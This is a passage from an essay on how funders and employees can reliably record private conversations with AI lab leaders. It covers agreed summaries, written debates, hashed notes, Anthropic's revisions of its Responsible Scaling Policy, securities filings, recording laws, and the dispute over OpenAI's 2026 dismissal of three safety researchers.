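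For more formal meetings, the two sides can agree on a summary. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues note that in business and diplomacy, a participant may write the record, or a team of assistants may listen in and write it. Lab leaders and funders could name a note-taker before they start and give each side a few days to correct the draft. If they still disagree, the summary should contain both versions. Otherwise people tend to settle on a phrase vague enough for everyone, which is how "meaningfully" might get into a document. The main drawback is the time this takes, particularly once lawyers read the draft. Even one agreed paragraph from Sunak's summit would have shown whether the labs had promised to let the British government test their models before release.

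People can also hold the whole conversation in writing. In late 2022 the London AI company Conjecture organised written debates with people from other organisations in the field about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In one, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture debated Paul Christiano, who then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, by text chat. Conjecture published the transcript with a summary in early 2023, so nobody has to remember what either man argued. Typing is slow, and it suits a debate better than a negotiation. People also polish what they type, and text loses stress and tone. "We don't plan to *release* it" and "We don't *plan* to release it" are different reassurances, but they look the same in plain text.

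Sometimes the document under discussion is the best record. In early 2023 Sam Altman showed a draft of OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* to Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. Soares later published his comments and marked the passages that Altman had cut or added in the final version. He thought Altman had reworded sentences to leave room for more views but hadn't changed his mind on their main disagreements. Readers can compare the texts to judge whether he was right. Soares also suspected that his comments had been too polite to convey how strongly he disagreed, which he might never have noticed after a conversation. Anyone who wants to publish comments on a private draft should ask permission first, because leaders who expect to see their drafts published will stop sharing them. Drafts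 can mislead, since people try out sentences they don't believe, as Brockman did in his journal.

Someone who can't share or publish a note can still establish its date. The writer can leave a sealed copy with a lawyer, or compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if a single character of the text changes, and send only the code to a friend. Years later, anyone can check that the note matches the code. Either method takes little effort and keeps the note private, but it proves only that the note existed by that date. A dishonest person could seal one note describing a promise and another describing none, and later reveal whichever was useful. The person holding the copies or codes should therefore know how many there are.

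The last practice is to agree at the start on what people may repeat. Many policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule works for ideas but poorly for a lab's plans, because a reader needs to know whether the speaker ran the lab or had just joined it. A better agreement would cover whom the listener may tell, whether they may name the speaker, and what they may do if the speaker later publicly denies the remark.

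Calling a conversation "private" doesn't settle whether it may be recorded or repeated. In February 2017 Trump's chief of staff, Reince Priebus, asked Comey whether their conversation was "private" before asking him a sensitive question. Comey answered it, then wrote a memo about the conversation. Agreeing on terms beforehand takes a minute and may make the talk more guarded. One person can still break the terms, but the other can then at least point to what they agreed.

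### What Anthropic's written promises settled

A lab can change a commitment after putting it in writing. Anthropic, for example, has several times revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It undertook to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models |
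| October 2024 | It allowed up to six months of further improvement to a model between full assessments, instead of three |
| May 2025 | It narrowed the group of insiders against whom it had to protect its models, about a week before releasing the first model covered by that standard |
| February 2026 | It dropped the pledge to pause even if its rivals did not |

Because the old versions of the policy are public, critics and Anthropic argue mainly about whether the changes were justified, whereas people still disagree about whether Amodei made any pledge in his conversation with Moskovitz. The policy also said that Anthropic could amend it with its board's approval, so a careful reader in 2023 could have known that the pledge was revisable. A dinner guest would probably not have thought to ask about that.

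Putting the pledge in writing did not make Anthropic keep it. Compared with a memory, the written policy is far better evidence of what the company said and whether it made a commitment, but only somewhat better evidence of what the lab intends now.

A company can face greater legal risk for a false statement in a securities filing. In the United States, a company files an S-1 before it sells shares to the public. If the final version contains a false statement about something that matters to investors, or leaves out a fact they needed, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company can be liable even if nobody meant to deceive them. Suppose this risk reduced the probability that an insincere leader would give a reassurance from 0.7, the figure in the first example of a worried funder, to 0.3, while a sincere leader would still give one with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio would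 rise from 1.29 to 3, and a reader who began 50% confident that the leader was sincere would become 75% confident instead of 56%.

In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in an amended S-1, where lawyers presumably weighed every word, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It said it had decided this "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Someone who heard the same thing at a party could easily have remembered it as "Anthropic says its AI is already building the next one", which is a different claim.

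The threat of a lawsuit also distorts what companies write. Investors rarely sue a company for warning them too much, so a filing that mentions a danger is weak evidence that the company believes the danger is real. A flat statement that something has or hasn't happened is more informative. Courts are more forgiving of opinions and expectations that a company honestly held at the time. An S-1 can therefore be good evidence of what a lab expected when it filed, but it doesn't oblige the lab to keep to its plans.

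### Why people keep so few records

A recording is the most reliable record of a conversation, but making one secretly can be illegal. Federal law and most American states let people record their own conversations without telling the other person. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone consents, and its civil courts generally won't accept the recording as evidence. The same law probably covers software that transcribes meetings. Nobody needs consent to write notes afterwards, which is one reason to rely on notes instead.

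Contracts can stop people from making even good notes public. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them, and Anthropic changed its similar agreements that year. Such terms also distort which accounts the public hears, because people who never signed are free to talk. A former employee's silence about a disputed conversation is therefore very weak evidence that nothing happened.

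A third obstacle is that people say less when they know someone is taking notes. Mueller reported that Trump asked his White House counsel, Don McGahn, why he took notes of their conversations. A lab leader might reasonably tell a funder over dinner that the safety team is too small, but never repeat it to someone who would ask for confirmation by email. Admissions that could hurt the speaker are the most informative remarks a listener can hear, so a funder who documents everything may end up with a detailed record that contains mostly reassurances. It is probably best to ask for confirmation only of the few statements that a decision depends on, and to keep private notes of the rest.

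Employees have more to fear than funders do. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about what staff may tell people outside the company. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

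OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. After the researchers objected publicly, OpenAI wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

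Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking information to a news site about models that are harder to monitor. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account, which she had from earlier recruiting work. The letter says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

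*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes a dispute between workers who say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety and a company that says they mishandled information. The motive is hard to establish from outside, but the letter makes several claims that a record could confirm. Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive should be timestamped. OpenAI's "clear policies" and the ones the researchers describe as unsettled may be different rules, since a company can have a clear rule about confidential documents and no settled rule about talking to an auditor. The text of the policies in force that summer would show whether they are.

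The researchers gave details that OpenAI could disprove, which counts slightly in their favour. But they were answering accusations they had partly pieced together from rumours, and OpenAI may know of conduct that the letter doesn't mention. An employer also has legitimate reasons not to publish a dismissed employee's file.

Korbak's account of the reason OpenAI gave him also rests on a remembered conversation. He wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI has not confirmed this. He published his account about a week after the meeting, soon enough to be fairly reliable about the gist, but he was angry and had reason to remember the explanation that reflected worst on OpenAI. A dismissal letter would have settled what the company told him, though perhaps not its real reason.

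Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made OpenAI's staff more careful about what they write down and whom they send it to. The letter asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that they don't have to guess. Clear rules would also protect OpenAI by letting it cite the rule an employee broke.

Comey could prove what he had written because he kept copies at home, which broke FBI policy. The three researchers presumably lost access to their work accounts when they lost their jobs. They can describe the approvals they say they had, but OpenAI has the emails. If they had kept copies of their messages, they might have committed the offence OpenAI accuses them of.
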